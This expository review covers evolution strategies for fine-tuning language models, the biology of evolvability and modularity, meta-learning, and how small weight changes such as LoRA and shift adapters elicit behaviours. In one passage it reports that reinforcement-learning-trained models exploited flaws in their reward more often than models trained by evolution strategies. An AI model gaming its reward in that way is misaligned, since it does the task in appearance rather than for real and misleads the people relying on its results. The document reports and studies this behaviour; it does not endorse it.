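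The size of this advantage depends on how well the alternatives are tuned. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qiu and colleagues reported 14.4% for evolution strategies and 0.3% for PPO. In Gan and Isola's later comparison, the two methods scored 14.9% and 14.8% on that model, but evolution strategies still had a clear lead on the 3-billion-parameter model.

Repeated rounds help considerably if the goal is one good model. Yoshihara and Hamade compared random guessing with evolution strategies on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using about the same number of test answers for each. On Countdown, the best of 3,000 guesses scored 16.2%, even with their improved noise, while evolution strategies scored 35.7%. On GSM8K, guessing scored 64.4% and evolution strategies scored 73.1%. The improvements that one random step can produce are therefore a poor guide to what many selected steps can achieve.

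*Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026) gives a theorem on why the best of N random perturbations picks up a useful signal even in a model with billions of weights. Suppose that moving in one direction would improve the model. The noise component along that direction is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, regardless of the number of weights. Among 5,000 perturbations, the largest such component averages about 3.7σ. The rest of the noise points in other directions, and the search works only if that noise does little harm. It does less harm in a wide basin, so robustness makes improvements easier to find by chance.

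Evolution strategies may also increase robustness. They raise the average score of many randomly perturbed copies of a model, which favours weights that still score well after small changes. Qiu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on small networks in which models trained this way withstood perturbations better than models trained by optimizing a single set of weights. They think the same property explains why their models were less likely than those trained with reinforcement learning to exploit flaws in the reward, but they haven't tested this explanation separately.

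Cendra and colleagues describe EGGROLL, a later version of evolution strategies that uses low-rank noise to reduce the computing resources each copy needs, which allows populations in the hundreds of thousands. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses evolution strategies to make a model's answers agree with its reports about its own knowledge. The model produces the answers and the reports separately, and ordinary training would treat them as unrelated examples. Evolution strategies need only one score for each perturbed model, so that score can depend on how well the two agree.

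## How varied past conditions make useful changes common

In Gan and Isola's small curve-predicting network, useful alternatives lay close to the trained weights only after pretraining on varied data. Evolutionary biologists have studied a similar effect for decades. Mutations in organisms are useful often enough for evolution to work, whereas random changes to a working machine nearly always make it worse. Selection can't explain this by adapting organisms in advance to environments that don't exist yet. One explanation is that the genotype-phenotype map, the way genes determine traits, itself evolves.

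Wagner and Altenberg reached this idea by comparing biology with computer programs that improve designs through simulated mutation and selection. How well these programs work depends heavily on how they encode a design as a genotype. In organisms, genes affect what other genes do, so the encoding is itself partly genetic and can change over generations. Wagner and Altenberg therefore distinguished variation, the differences in a population now, from variability, the population's capacity to produce new differences. The biologist Massimo Pigliucci considers this distinction a key idea in the study of evolvability.

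Wagner and Altenberg expected evolvable maps to be modular. In a modular map, a gene mostly affects traits that serve one function and has little effect on the rest, so a mutation can improve a limb without harming the jaw. In 1996, they reviewed several models of how modularity might evolve but thought too little was known to judge them. Simulations have since shown some conditions under which modularity evolves.

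### Goals that share parts

Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, evolved populations of 5,000 logic circuits. Each genotype was a string of bits that specified the wiring of up to twelve NAND gates. A circuit had four inputs and one output, and its fitness was the share of the 16 input combinations for which it gave the right answer. One of the goals was

(x XOR y) OR (w XOR z)

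Some populations had this goal for all 100,000 generations, while for others one part of it changed every 20 generations. For instance, an XOR became EQ, which is true if its two inputs are equal. That swap changes the right answer for eight of the 16 combinations. Parter and colleagues call these modularly varying goals because they differ but are made of the same kinds of parts.

After a few thousand generations, populations with varying goals could usually switch to an earlier goal with one or two mutations. Populations with a fixed goal needed about five times as many mutations and a dozen times as many generations. RNA molecules of 76 nucleotides also evolved to switch quickly when the target structure alternated between a clover leaf and versions with one of its hairpins opened.

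The threshold unit with 27 settings shows how a population can stay close to an old goal without foresight. Suppose the goal alternates between "always 0" and x1. Only (1, 0, 0) computes x1, and just two of the 12 settings for "always 0" are one mutation away from it, (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, −1). When the goal changes back to "always 0", the population enters that neutral set at one of these two settings. If the goal soon changes again, the population is probably still nearby. With a constant goal, it has time to drift to (−1, −1, −1), which is fully robust but four mutations away from x1. Parter and colleagues found the same pattern in populations with varying goals, which were less robust and seemed to sit at the edge of their neutral set, close to the neutral sets of earlier goals.

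This is only memory, so Parter and colleagues tested for generalization by mixing equal numbers of genotypes from the two kinds of population and giving them a new goal. If the goal combined familiar parts in a new way, the genotypes with a varied past took over in about 75% of circuit runs and 68% of RNA runs. If one part was unfamiliar, they took over in about 70% of circuit runs, but a varied past made no significant difference for RNA. If the goal was a random function, both kinds of circuit were equally likely to take over.

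The advantage thus depends on how the new goal relates to the old ones. All the circuit goals had the form f(g(x, y), h(w, z)), so none required comparing x directly with w. Only 520 of the 65,536 possible functions of four inputs (0.8%) have this form. A varied past helped with these functions because the circuits had separate modules for the two pairs of inputs, and a mutation in one module had little effect on the others. When the goal alternated between unrelated functions, evolution usually found no genotype that could switch quickly. Populations did learn to switch between the few unrelated pairs that happened to have solutions close together, but they remained poor at new goals.

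The adaptable circuits used more gates than the task required. They lost most of their advantage within a few tens of generations when Parter and colleagues stopped changing the goal and slightly favoured smaller circuits.

Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) analysed modularly varying goals in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, using a model simple enough to solve with equations. There too, modular structure emerges rapidly and populations reach their goals sooner than under a constant goal, so the effect isn't limited to circuits or RNA.

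### Sensitivity without modules

Varying conditions can also make populations more evolvable without making them modular. Draghi and Wagner (2009), in *The evolutionary dynamics of evolvability in a gene network model*, simulated networks of four genes. Each gene worked like the threshold unit without b, switching on if the weights from the active genes added up to more than zero. The phenotype was the pattern of active genes the network settled on, one of 16 possible patterns. The optimal pattern changed every 100 generations, and each mismatch with it halved an individual's fitness.

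To measure a genotype's evolvability, Draghi and Wagner made 1,000 copies of it, let them evolve towards each of the other 15 patterns for 25 generations, and calculated how much of the distance they covered. Evolvability rose in changing environments but not in constant ones. They attributed this mainly to a balance between activating and repressing weights. When repression strongly dominates, a network switches all its genes off, and small mutations don't change that. When activation slightly outweighs repression, a few small mutations can produce networks with any number of active genes. The sum of the weights explained about 23% of the differences in evolvability among random networks.

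These populations became more evolvable by becoming less robust. This didn't require goals with shared parts, but with only 16 patterns and 64 periods, few goals could be unfamiliar. The experiment therefore supports the claim that populations can stay close to recurring phenotypes, but it is weak evidence about generalization. Similarly, *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* reports simulations of hosts and parasites in which innovation came from sensitivity to mutation. Modules did not evolve, even when only half the genes took part in the contest.

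Modules can also evolve when goals do not change over time. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* describes a case in which one genotype has to produce different patterns of gene activity in different parts of the body. Separate modules let evolution add a new pattern without disrupting the old ones. Language models are similar in that the same weights have to produce responses to many kinds of prompt.

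### Evolution as learning from examples

Richard Watson and colleagues use learning theory to explain these results. In 2014 they showed that selection changes the interactions between genes in the same way that a simple learning rule changes the weights of a neural network. *Evolutionary Connectionism* (Watson, Mills and colleagues, 2015) extends the argument to ecosystems and to the origin of new kinds of organism.

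The central claim is that a system exposed to varied but related environments can come to vary in ways that fit the structure those environments share, just as a learner generalizes from examples. This exposure does not help it adapt to unrelated environments.

Suppose traits 1 and 2 belong to one module and trait 3 to another, and each trait has a target value of +1 or −1. A positive interaction between two traits pushes them towards the same value, so it is useful whenever their targets match, whether both are +1 or both are −1. Selection therefore strengthens the interaction roughly in proportion to the product of the two target values.

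| Environment | Trait 1 | Trait 2 | Trait 3 | Trait 1 × trait 2 | Trait 1 × trait 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| C | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Total | | | | +3 | −1 |

The +3 reflects a real regularity, that traits 1 and 2 always match. The −1 is an accident of having only three environments. In a fourth environment, where all three traits should be −1, the first interaction helps and the second hinders. If the population had experienced all four environments, the totals would have been +4 and 0. Machine-learning researchers call learning this kind of accident overfitting.

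In *How evolution learns to generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) tested whether remedies for overfitting also work in evolution. The phenotypes they used resembled insects with four features, such as wings and antennae, each controlled by four traits. They evolved a gene network on three of the eight feature combinations in a class, then gave it random starting activity and recorded which phenotypes developed.

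The results depended on how often the target changed. When the target changed every two generations, the network always produced the same compromise, which matched none of the three targets. When it changed every four million generations, the network learned only the first target. At 40,000 generations, the network learned all three and also produced three new combinations, though less often than the three targets. With further evolution at a similar rate of change, it got better at the past targets and worse at the class as a whole. No rate of change made the network produce all eight combinations.

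Adding noise to the targets helped a little, as did a fitness penalty that favoured weak interactions. A penalty that favoured few interactions worked best, and the network then produced all eight combinations. This is probably because a penalty on the number of interactions reduces each one by the same amount. In the table, subtracting 1 from the size of each total leaves +2 and 0, so the accidental interaction disappears. A penalty that favours weak interactions shrinks them in proportion, for instance to +1.5 and −0.5, so the accidental interaction remains. But the penalty on number suited this problem because the features were independent, and setting it too high prevented the network from learning anything.

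Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, expects organisms with more complex gene regulation to generalize better to new environments. The prediction is based on double descent, a pattern in machine learning in which the error on new data often falls as a model gets larger, rises when the model has just enough parameters to memorize its training data, and then falls again as it grows further. If regulatory connections act as parameters and past environments as training data, yeast should generalize better than bacteria, and multicellular organisms better than yeast. Old regulatory circuits should also generalize better than recent ones.

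Frank offers these as predictions, without new data. The simulations by Kouvaris and colleagues don't fit the simplest version of the idea, that having more parameters than data is enough to prevent overfitting. Their networks had several times as many interactions as there were trait values in the three targets, yet they overfitted without a penalty or noise. The outcome evidently also depends on how the search settles on one of the many solutions that fit.

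### Whether selection favours evolvability itself

Most biologists accept that evolvability can change, but they disagree about whether selection increases it because it is useful or whether it is a by-product of selection for present fitness. Draghi and Wagner list the main objections to the first view. A future benefit can't help a genotype survive now. If the benefit goes to the whole population, only competition between groups could favour evolvability. Recombination during sexual reproduction may also separate a gene that promotes useful mutations from those mutations. This happens to genes that raise the mutation rate, because a useful mutation works just as well without the gene that helped to cause it.

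A simple model shows when a future benefit can matter. Suppose the environment changes every T generations. After each change, an evolvable lineage adapts δ generations sooner than its rival, and during that time its fitness is higher by a fraction s. In every generation, its evolvability costs it a fraction c. Over one full cycle, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two lineages' numbers changes by about

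sδ − cT

With s = 0.1, δ = 100, c = 0.008 and T = 1,000, this is 10 − 8 = 2, so the evolvable lineage has a net advantage on average. But before the next change, the penalty c alone reduces its numbers relative to its rival by a factor of e^8, or about 3,000. In a population of 1,000, it would probably die out before it could benefit from the change. Selection for evolvability therefore works best when changes are frequent, the gain is large and the penalty is small.

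The simulations by Draghi and Wagner met these conditions and let them observe the process directly. Individuals that produced a beneficial mutant were more evolvable than their contemporaries, and the mutants inherited almost the same evolvability (correlation 0.96). The beneficial mutations did not tend to raise evolvability. Evolvable genotypes spread because they produced more beneficial mutants, so evolvability was selected for and was not just a by-product. Evolvability declined between adaptations.

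Evolvability rose even with recombination, including when every offspring inherited each connection at random from one of two parents. A beneficial mutation in these networks works only in combination with many other weights, so it can't easily spread without them. When Draghi and Wagner made selection ten times weaker, evolvability still rose in sexual populations, but less than in asexual ones.

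By contrast, Kouvaris and colleagues showed that evolvability can also arise as a by-product. They simulated a single genotype and accepted a mutation only if it raised fitness in the current environment. With no rival lineages, selection could not favour a genotype for the quality of its future mutants. The interactions that survived had been useful in one environment after another, and they also happened to be useful in new environments of the same class.

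Both mechanisms work in simulations, but the by-product mechanism needs weaker assumptions. How much either contributes in nature is still unclear. Ordinary neural network training updates one set of weights and has no competing lineages, so only the by-product mechanism could apply to it, unless developers build selection for adaptability into the training method.

### Training a network to adapt quickly

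Meta-learning does build it in. In its best-known form, MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), a developer looks for starting weights that perform well after a few steps of training on any of several tasks. Ordinary training on a mixture of tasks minimizes the sum of their losses L_i at the current weights w. With a single step of size η, MAML minimizes

sum over tasks of L_i(w − η × gradient of L_i at w)

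The two objectives can lead to very different weights. Suppose a model has a single weight w, the losses on its two tasks are w² and 0.1(w − 1)², and η is 0.5. One step solves the first task from any starting point but covers only a tenth of the distance to the solution of the second. Training on the mixture ends at w = 0.09, with a total loss of 0.09. MAML ends at w = 1, where the total loss is 1, about eleven times as high. But from there, one step on either task brings its loss to zero, whereas from w = 0.09 a step on the second task leaves a loss of 0.067.

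Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, evolved the starting weights of neural networks. In each generation, they briefly trained every network by gradient descent and then scored it. The highest-scoring networks became parents, but their offspring inherited the weights from before training, plus random noise. Learning therefore influenced evolution without being inherited directly, which biologists call the Baldwin effect.

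One task was to learn facts about a set of items, such as that a canary can fly and sing. After 4,000 generations of evolution, the networks were no better at this task before training than they had been at the start. But they learned it in 148 passes through the data, compared with 1,597 for networks without this evolutionary history. This is consistent with the one-weight example, where the best starting point for learning also has a high loss.

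The journal eLife published the study with reviews, and its editors judged the evidence incomplete. The two reviewers raised several objections:

- The study has no control in which networks go through repeated brief training and added noise without selection, so it is unclear how much selection contributes.
- The networks evolved on one task and then learned the same task. Evolution prepares animals for many tasks, so a better test would evolve the networks on several.
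- The results may depend strongly on settings such as the amount of training per generation. Only three networks in each generation became parents.
- The method is very close to ES-MAML, a 2020 version of MAML that uses evolution strategies, and Hinton and Nowlan had already simulated the inheritance of untrained starting conditions in 1987.

One reviewer also suggested that learning may have been faster simply because evolution had pushed the network's internal representations of all the items apart, so that gradient descent only had to attach the right facts to each.

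The most important objection for evolvability is that Midler and Vazquez used a single task. They show that selection can find weights that perform poorly on a task but let a network learn it quickly. They did not test whether those weights also help with related tasks, which is where Parter and colleagues found the benefit of varied past conditions.

### Whether ordinary pretraining does the same

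Developers usually pretrain language models on one broad mixture of text, without rewarding fast adaptation. Such training often ends in a flat minimum, where most small weight changes barely raise the loss. *The Red Queen's Race in Weight Space*, a short online note, distinguishes this flatness from evolvability. Flatness concerns the loss on the present data and corresponds to mutational robustness, while evolvability concerns the distance to a good solution for different data. In the threshold unit, (−1, −1, −1) is the more robust setting for "always 0", but (0, 0, 0) is closer to x1. A wide basin makes improvements easier to find by chance, but it doesn't determine which new behaviours are close.

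The note also asks whether training on data that change over time differs from training on a fixed mixture of the same data. There is a small mathematical difference. Suppose a model takes one step on task A and one on task B, and let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the two losses. Averaged over both orders, the result differs from a single joint step with gradient g_A + g_B by approximately

(η²/2) × gradient of (g_A · g_B)

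The product g_A · g_B is positive when a small step that lowers one loss also lowers the other. Alternating between the tasks therefore moves the weights slightly towards places where learning one task helps with the other. Ordinary pretraining also alternates, because each step uses a different random batch from the mixture. The effect is weak because η² is small. It is strongest when successive batches differ in content, and large, well-mixed batches differ less.

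A fixed mixture could also produce useful structure, much as specialization produces modules, because one set of weights has to handle many kinds of text. Gan and Isola's curve experiment is consistent with this, but the training mixture included the straight lines they tested, so the network may have retained lines without becoming better at learning new kinds of curve. To separate these possibilities, researchers could train one network on a mixture and another on the same data in alternating blocks, then compare how far each network's weights must move to learn a related task absent from both networks' training data.

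## Which behaviours fine-tuning reaches with small changes

How far a network's weights must move to produce a new behaviour depends on how we measure the move. Researchers use at least five measures:

- the norm of the weight change, which is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes
- the rank of the change to each weight matrix, which LoRA limits
- the number of parameters that training adjusts
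- the number of training steps or examples
- the description length, meaning the number of bits needed to specify the change to someone who already has the original model

A change can be very small by one of these measures and large by another. Suppose we try 5,000 sets of random noise with σ = 0.001 on a model with 7 billion weights and keep the best one, a simplified form of RandOpt. The winning change has a norm of about 84 and practically full rank, but anyone with the same model and random number generator can reconstruct it from its place in the list, which takes only 13 bits to specify. The norm is also a poor guide to a change's effect unless we know the direction. Chen and colleagues found that models withstood sizeable steps in random directions but collapsed after a very small step in the worst direction.

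Most studies of fine-tuning count parameters, examples or bits, so they leave open how far the weights travel.

### Intrinsic dimension

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how few numbers training has to adjust. They used a method that Li and colleagues had introduced in 2018. It chooses d random directions in weight space, fixes them as the columns of a matrix P, and trains only a list z of d numbers:

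weights = pretrained weights + Pz

Each trained number moves all the weights along one random direction. The intrinsic dimension is the fewest trained numbers needed to reach 90% of the score of ordinary fine-tuning.

Adjusting 207 numbers was enough to teach RoBERTa-Large, a language model with hundreds of millions of weights, to tell whether two sentences are paraphrases. Recognizing duplicate questions took 774. BERT-Base, an older and smaller model, needed 1,608 for paraphrases and 8,030 for duplicate questions.

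These figures also indicate how much of weight space gives a good score. In a room, a random straight line through a given point almost always hits an endless flat wall, which has one dimension fewer than the room, but almost never hits a thin wire, which has two fewer. The line has one dimension, so it can make up for only one missing dimension. By the same rough reasoning, if a random search in 207 dimensions succeeds, the good solutions extend in all but about 207 of the hundreds of millions of directions.

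Aghajanyan and colleagues also retrained RoBERTa-Base from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 steps. It fell throughout pretraining, although pretraining did not include those tasks. Larger models tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions, but the comparison used existing models, which also differed in their training.

The 90% criterion is fairly lenient. If ordinary fine-tuning scores 85%, the target is 76.5%. On a yes-or-no task where guessing scores 50%, a model can reach that target with only about three quarters of ordinary fine-tuning's improvement over guessing.

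### Thirteen trained numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) cut the number of trained parameters much further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school mathematics by adjusting only 13 numbers. Even at rank 1, its lowest setting, ordinary LoRA trains about 3 million numbers in a Llama model with 8 billion weights. Their method, TinyLoRA, first finds the two directions in which each weight matrix amplifies signals most. It combines these directions in fixed random ways and trains only how much of each combination to add. Many matrices can share the same trained numbers.

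The result depended on the type of training. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct final answers, while supervised training taught models to imitate worked solutions. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K.

| Trained numbers | Reinforcement learning | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because the two methods supply different information. A reward based on whether the answer is right carries at most one bit, which is about the task. A worked solution carries many more bits, but they are mostly about its wording, and the training signal doesn't separate the useful ones from the rest.

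The change consisted of thirteen 16-bit numbers, or 208 bits, so training could select one of at most 2^208 models. Although the change was this small, training used 90,000 sampled answers, four for each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes.

The size of the improvement is less clear. The model's original score is 76% in the text, but 88.2% in a table that takes its baselines from another group's evaluation. With the higher baseline, the gain from training 13 numbers would be about three points instead of 15. The average over six mathematics benchmarks, most of them harder, is better evidence. It was 40.3% for the original model, 50.1% with 13 trained numbers and 55.2% after training all 7.6 billion weights. Training 13 numbers produced about two thirds of the gain from training every weight.

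Larger models needed fewer trained numbers. Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models and barely improved with fewer than five. Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. So few trained numbers may have been enough because the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. All the experiments were on mathematics, so they don't show whether other behaviours can be learned with as few trained numbers.

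### The part of an update that all inputs share

A change of 26 bytes can't contain much detail about individual problems. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, tested whether fine-tuning has much the same effect on every input. For each token, each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. For each input, they subtracted the original model's hidden state from the fine-tuned model's. The average of these differences is the part of the update that all inputs share, and whatever remains for a particular input is the input-specific part.

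Suppose fine-tuning adds (3, 1) to the hidden state for one input and (3, −1) for another. The shared part is (3, 0), and the input-specific parts are (0, 1) and (0, −1). Each added vector has a squared length of 10, and the shared part accounts for 9 of that, or 90%.

In LoRA, the same split applies to what the adapter adds at each weight matrix. If z is the hidden state that enters the matrix and μ is its average over many inputs, then

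BAz = BAμ + BA(z − μ)

The term BAμ is a constant vector, so one can keep only this term, or remove it, and test the model again.

Gröger and colleagues trained rank-8 LoRAs on 18 models with about 0.5 to 27 billion weights, using 17 tasks that test knowledge and reasoning, and nine other behaviours. On the 17 tasks, the part of the change in hidden states that was shared across inputs accounted for 83% of the change's squared length. The changes for different inputs also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity to the shared part of 0.91, where 1 means the same direction.

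The similarity of directions is weaker evidence than it looks, because even an untrained LoRA with random weights had a cosine similarity of 0.84. This is because the hidden states at the end of different prompts have a lot in common. The tests that keep or remove the shared part are more informative, and the table shows how much of LoRA's improvement over the original model remained in each.

| Kind of behaviour | Examples | Shared part only | Shared part removed |
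|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and reasoning tasks | science questions, topic of an article | 85% | 61% |
| Traits | answering in French or as a pirate | 88% | 33% |
| Rules the model already knows | copying the input, returning its last word | 92% | 57% |
| Arbitrary maps | a letter cipher, a lookup table | 74% | 26% |

On the tasks, the shared part of the update produces most of the gain on its own, but so does the rest of the update. Two other ways of removing the shared part left 84% and 75% of the gain. The traits and the arbitrary maps depend much more on the shared part.

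The arbitrary maps were the only behaviours whose rule the model could not have learned before fine-tuning. The cipher replaced the first letter of the input according to a fixed key, and the lookup table assigned an unrelated word to each first letter. The shared part kept 84% of the gain for the cipher and 64% for the lookup table. The cipher's figure is close to those for the traits, so the figures don't clearly separate old abilities from new ones.

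LoRA's limit on rank may also make the shared part more important. When Gröger and colleagues trained the same matrices without that limit, the model learned the traits about equally well, but the median update had an effective rank of about 47. The shared part alone then kept 69% of the gain on traits and 54% of the gain on the arbitrary maps, compared with 87% and 79% for LoRA in the same experiment.

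### One constant vector per layer

If the shared part causes most of the change in behaviour, it should be possible to train it directly. Gröger and colleagues did this with a "shift adapter", which adds one trained vector after each layer. Each vector is the same for every input and token. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, this means training 43,008 numbers, compared with 9.2 million for a rank-8 LoRA.

Across the 17 tasks and 18 models, the shift adapter averaged 0.746 accuracy, compared with 0.745 for LoRA and 0.620 for the original models. The two methods differed by at most 0.012 on any task. Raising LoRA's rank from 1 to 64 hardly changed the result. Training all the weights for the same number of steps as LoRA gave an average accuracy of 0.718.

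A constant vector can have different effects on different inputs because the frozen later layers are nonlinear. If we add 1 to the total input of a ReLU, the output rises from 2 to 3 when the total was 2, but stays at 0 when the total was −3. The same vector can therefore start a computation for some inputs and have no effect on others.

A small change can be enough to produce a behaviour, but finding the right vector still takes training. Gröger and colleagues compared shift adapters with vectors that other methods extract from the model's hidden states, for instance by subtracting the average state without a behaviour from the average state with it. On the nine behaviours, the best extracted vectors scored 0.17 on average, and the trained ones scored 0.68.

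The shift adapter didn't match LoRA on every test. In a test where Gemma-2-2B had to work 500 concepts into its answers, the shift adapter scored 0.867 and LoRA scored 0.914, on a scale from 0 to 2.

Gröger and colleagues conclude that pretrained models already have the abilities that most fine-tuning appears to add, and that adding a constant vector only activates them. The match with LoRA can't establish this alone, because a constant vector can also store new information. When the team trained shift adapters on random lookup tables of different sizes, the adapters could recall about 200 entries. On a table of 500 entries, they recalled only 115, while a rank-1 LoRA recalled about 95%.

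### Eliciting an ability and teaching a new one

A better way to tell stored information from an existing ability is to train on very few examples and test on new ones. On traits, shift adapters trained on eight examples kept 59% of the gain they had with 80, and on rules the model already knew, they kept 68%. The lookup table's entries had no pattern, so each one had to appear in the training data. After training on eight of the table's 26 letters, the adapters correctly answered 28% of the questions about those eight, but only 0.1% of the questions about the other 18.

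Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain the difference using information theory. If a model gives the correct label a probability of p, encoding that label with the model's predictions takes log2(1/p) bits. They measure this cost for each training label just before the model trains on it, add up the costs, and subtract what n new labels would cost after training:

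excess description length = total cost of n training labels − n × final cost per new label

Suppose encoding four training labels takes 3, 2, 1 and 1 bits, and encoding a new label with the final model takes 1 bit. The excess is 7 − (4 × 1) = 3 bits, which is the amount of useful information the model has absorbed. If the labels are random, training doesn't reduce the number of bits needed for a new label, so the excess is about zero even if the model memorizes every example.

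In this account, eliciting an ability can take very few examples because they only have to identify which of a few rules the model already knows applies. If a model is choosing between eight rules that each give a different answer to a question, one correct answer identifies the rule. Teaching many separate facts requires examples of all of them. For example, if each example shows one of 26 equally common letters at random, it takes about 100 examples on average to see every letter. Donoway and colleagues illustrate these effects with toy models and leave the measurements on language models to a companion paper.

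You can't always tell from the number of examples whether fine-tuning added something new or activated an existing ability. Gröger and colleagues trained early versions of OLMo-2-7B to answer in 42 non-Latin writing systems, such as Thai script, using 160 examples for each. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, LoRA succeeded with 40 to 42 of them, but a shift adapter succeeded with only seven or eight, and the shared part of the LoRA alone with none. After 105 billion tokens, the shift adapter succeeded with 38 to 41 and the shared part alone with 37 to 40. This suggests that LoRA was adding something new at the earlier stage and mostly activating an existing ability at the later one. But an answer counted as a success if it used the right script, which is a much lower standard than writing the language well.

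In a more direct test, they tried to predict, before training a shift adapter, what it could learn. They wrote six rules that each assign one of three answers to a list of invented words. Some depended on the first letter or the number of words, and others on the number of letters or vowels. One set of labels was random. They first checked whether they could predict the correct answer from the original model's hidden states with a linear formula, then trained a shift adapter on up to 10,000 examples.

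In four models, shift adapters learned only the rules whose answers the formula could already recover. Across the 24 combinations of rule and model, the adapters' accuracy and the formula's had a correlation of 0.98. The data form two clusters, one of high scores and one near chance, so the formula's predictions are less precise than this correlation suggests. The result supports using the formula to predict whether or not a constant push will work, at least for these simple rules. On two of the models, a rank-64 LoRA did better than chance on the vowel-count rule, where the shift adapter failed, so LoRA can add some computation that the original model lacks.

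### Wide targets and random guesses

Shift adapters can also be used to measure how wide a range of shifts produces a given behaviour. Gröger and colleagues took trained shifts for the nine behaviours, lengthened or shortened them, and rotated them in random directions. A typical shift kept at least half its effect when scaled to between 0.61 and 1.86 times its original length, or when rotated by up to 50°. When they trained the same behaviour twice, nearly all the points on a straight line between the two shifts worked as well as the ends. The shifts that produce a behaviour therefore seem to form one connected region, much like a connected neutral set.

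If a behaviour has a wide region in weight space, random changes to the weights should produce it more often. A test of this prediction repeated Gan and Isola's random search. For each model and behaviour, it generated 300 noisy copies of the model at each of several noise levels and retested the best 20 on new questions. A copy counted as an expert if it beat the original by at least 0.10. On GSM8K, 20% of the retested copies were experts, compared with only 1.3% on the nine behaviours.

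Experts were more common where the region was wider. The search found none for the quarter of model-behaviour pairs with the narrowest regions. In the other three quarters, from narrower to wider, it found at least one expert for 3%, 10% and 17% of the pairs. Among the eight models with any experts for these behaviours, region size and the share of experts had a rank correlation of 0.43.

Part of this relation may come from the definition of an expert, which required a gain of 0.10. The model also learned the behaviours with wider regions more strongly, which made that gain easier to reach. For the "grumpy critic" persona, a fully trained shift gained only 0.19 in a related experiment. A random copy with half that effect would lie inside the region but gain less than 0.10, so it would not count as an expert. The region measurements also came from changing hidden states, whereas the random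 search changed weights.

On GSM8K, a trained shift adapter solved 1.36 times as many of the experts' newly solved problems as chance would predict. But the cosine similarity between the adapter's and the experts' effects on the hidden states was only 0.23. Dufour and colleagues had obtained similar gains by adding the same random numbers to the logits for every question, which is also a constant shift, but applied at the output instead of inside the model. Both results are consistent with the idea that random noise helps largely by pushing a model the same way on every question.

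### What pretraining makes cheap to describe

Many of these results make sense if pretraining lowers the cost of describing certain solutions. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define that cost as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task. The program may use the model's weights without counting their length. If C(T) is the cost without the model and C(T|θ) is the cost with its weights θ, then

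information in the model about task T = C(T) − C(T|θ)

The superficial alignment hypothesis, from a 2023 paper by Zhou and colleagues, is that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use. In terms of program length, the hypothesis is that many tasks that would otherwise require a long program require only a short one when the program can use a pretrained model.

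The exact length of the shortest program cannot be computed, as with Kolmogorov complexity, but any program that works gives an upper limit. A program can contain compressed training examples, an adapter or a prompt, so fine-tuning with little data, fine-tuning with few parameters and prompting can all be compared by program length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested three models on mathematics, translation and following instructions. Programs of 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of these tasks.

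For models straight from pretraining, reaching the best scores often required programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, the same performance required programs several orders of magnitude shorter. The 13-number result also started from a model already trained to follow instructions, so earlier training had already made some of the necessary changes.

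Description length can also explain why the amount of data affects which solution a network learns. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the cheapest way to describe N training labels:

total cost = bits to describe the rule + N × extra bits per label

Suppose a crude shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and needs an extra 0.5 bits per label because it makes many mistakes. A better rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and needs an extra 0.05 bits per label. The shortcut uses fewer bits in total up to 2,000 examples, and the better rule uses fewer after that. In experiments with images of digits, networks changed which features they relied on in the order predicted by comparing total bits this way.

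Those experiments didn't involve fine-tuning, but the formula shows how pretraining could help. If the model already has most of the parts of the better rule, describing that rule might take only 150 additional bits. The better rule would then give the shorter total description after about 110 examples. Fine-tuning on a small dataset could therefore find a solution that training from scratch would find only with far more data.

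### The conditional bound applied to networks

In biology, the conditional bound caps the probability that a mutation turns phenotype x into phenotype y, and the cap falls as the conditional complexity K(y|x) rises. If the same bound holds for neural networks, behaviours with a short description, given what the model already does, should be easy to reach with small weight changes. This is an inference from work on other maps, and no published study appears to have tested the bound directly on a neural network. One could test it on a small network, such as the seven-input one that Valle Pérez and colleagues used, because its functions are strings of 128 digits. The test would apply many small perturbations to the network's weights and check whether the probability of each new function falls as its conditional complexity rises.

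The length of the prompt needed to specify a behaviour gives a rough idea of its conditional complexity in a large model. "Answer in French" is a complete description for a model that can follow it, while a prompt for an arbitrary lookup table has to list every entry. The shared part kept 88% of the gain on traits and 92% on known rules, but 74% on the arbitrary maps, which roughly agrees with this difference. These results don't test the bound, because they concern the composition of a trained update and the bound concerns the probability of a random change.

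The random search is closer to what the bound describes. It found experts for only three of the nine behaviours: copying the input, repeating it if a condition holds, and answering in bullet points. All three have short descriptions, and neither of the arbitrary maps had an expert in any model. But the search also found no experts for answering in French, which has a short description too. The bound allows this because it is only an upper limit.

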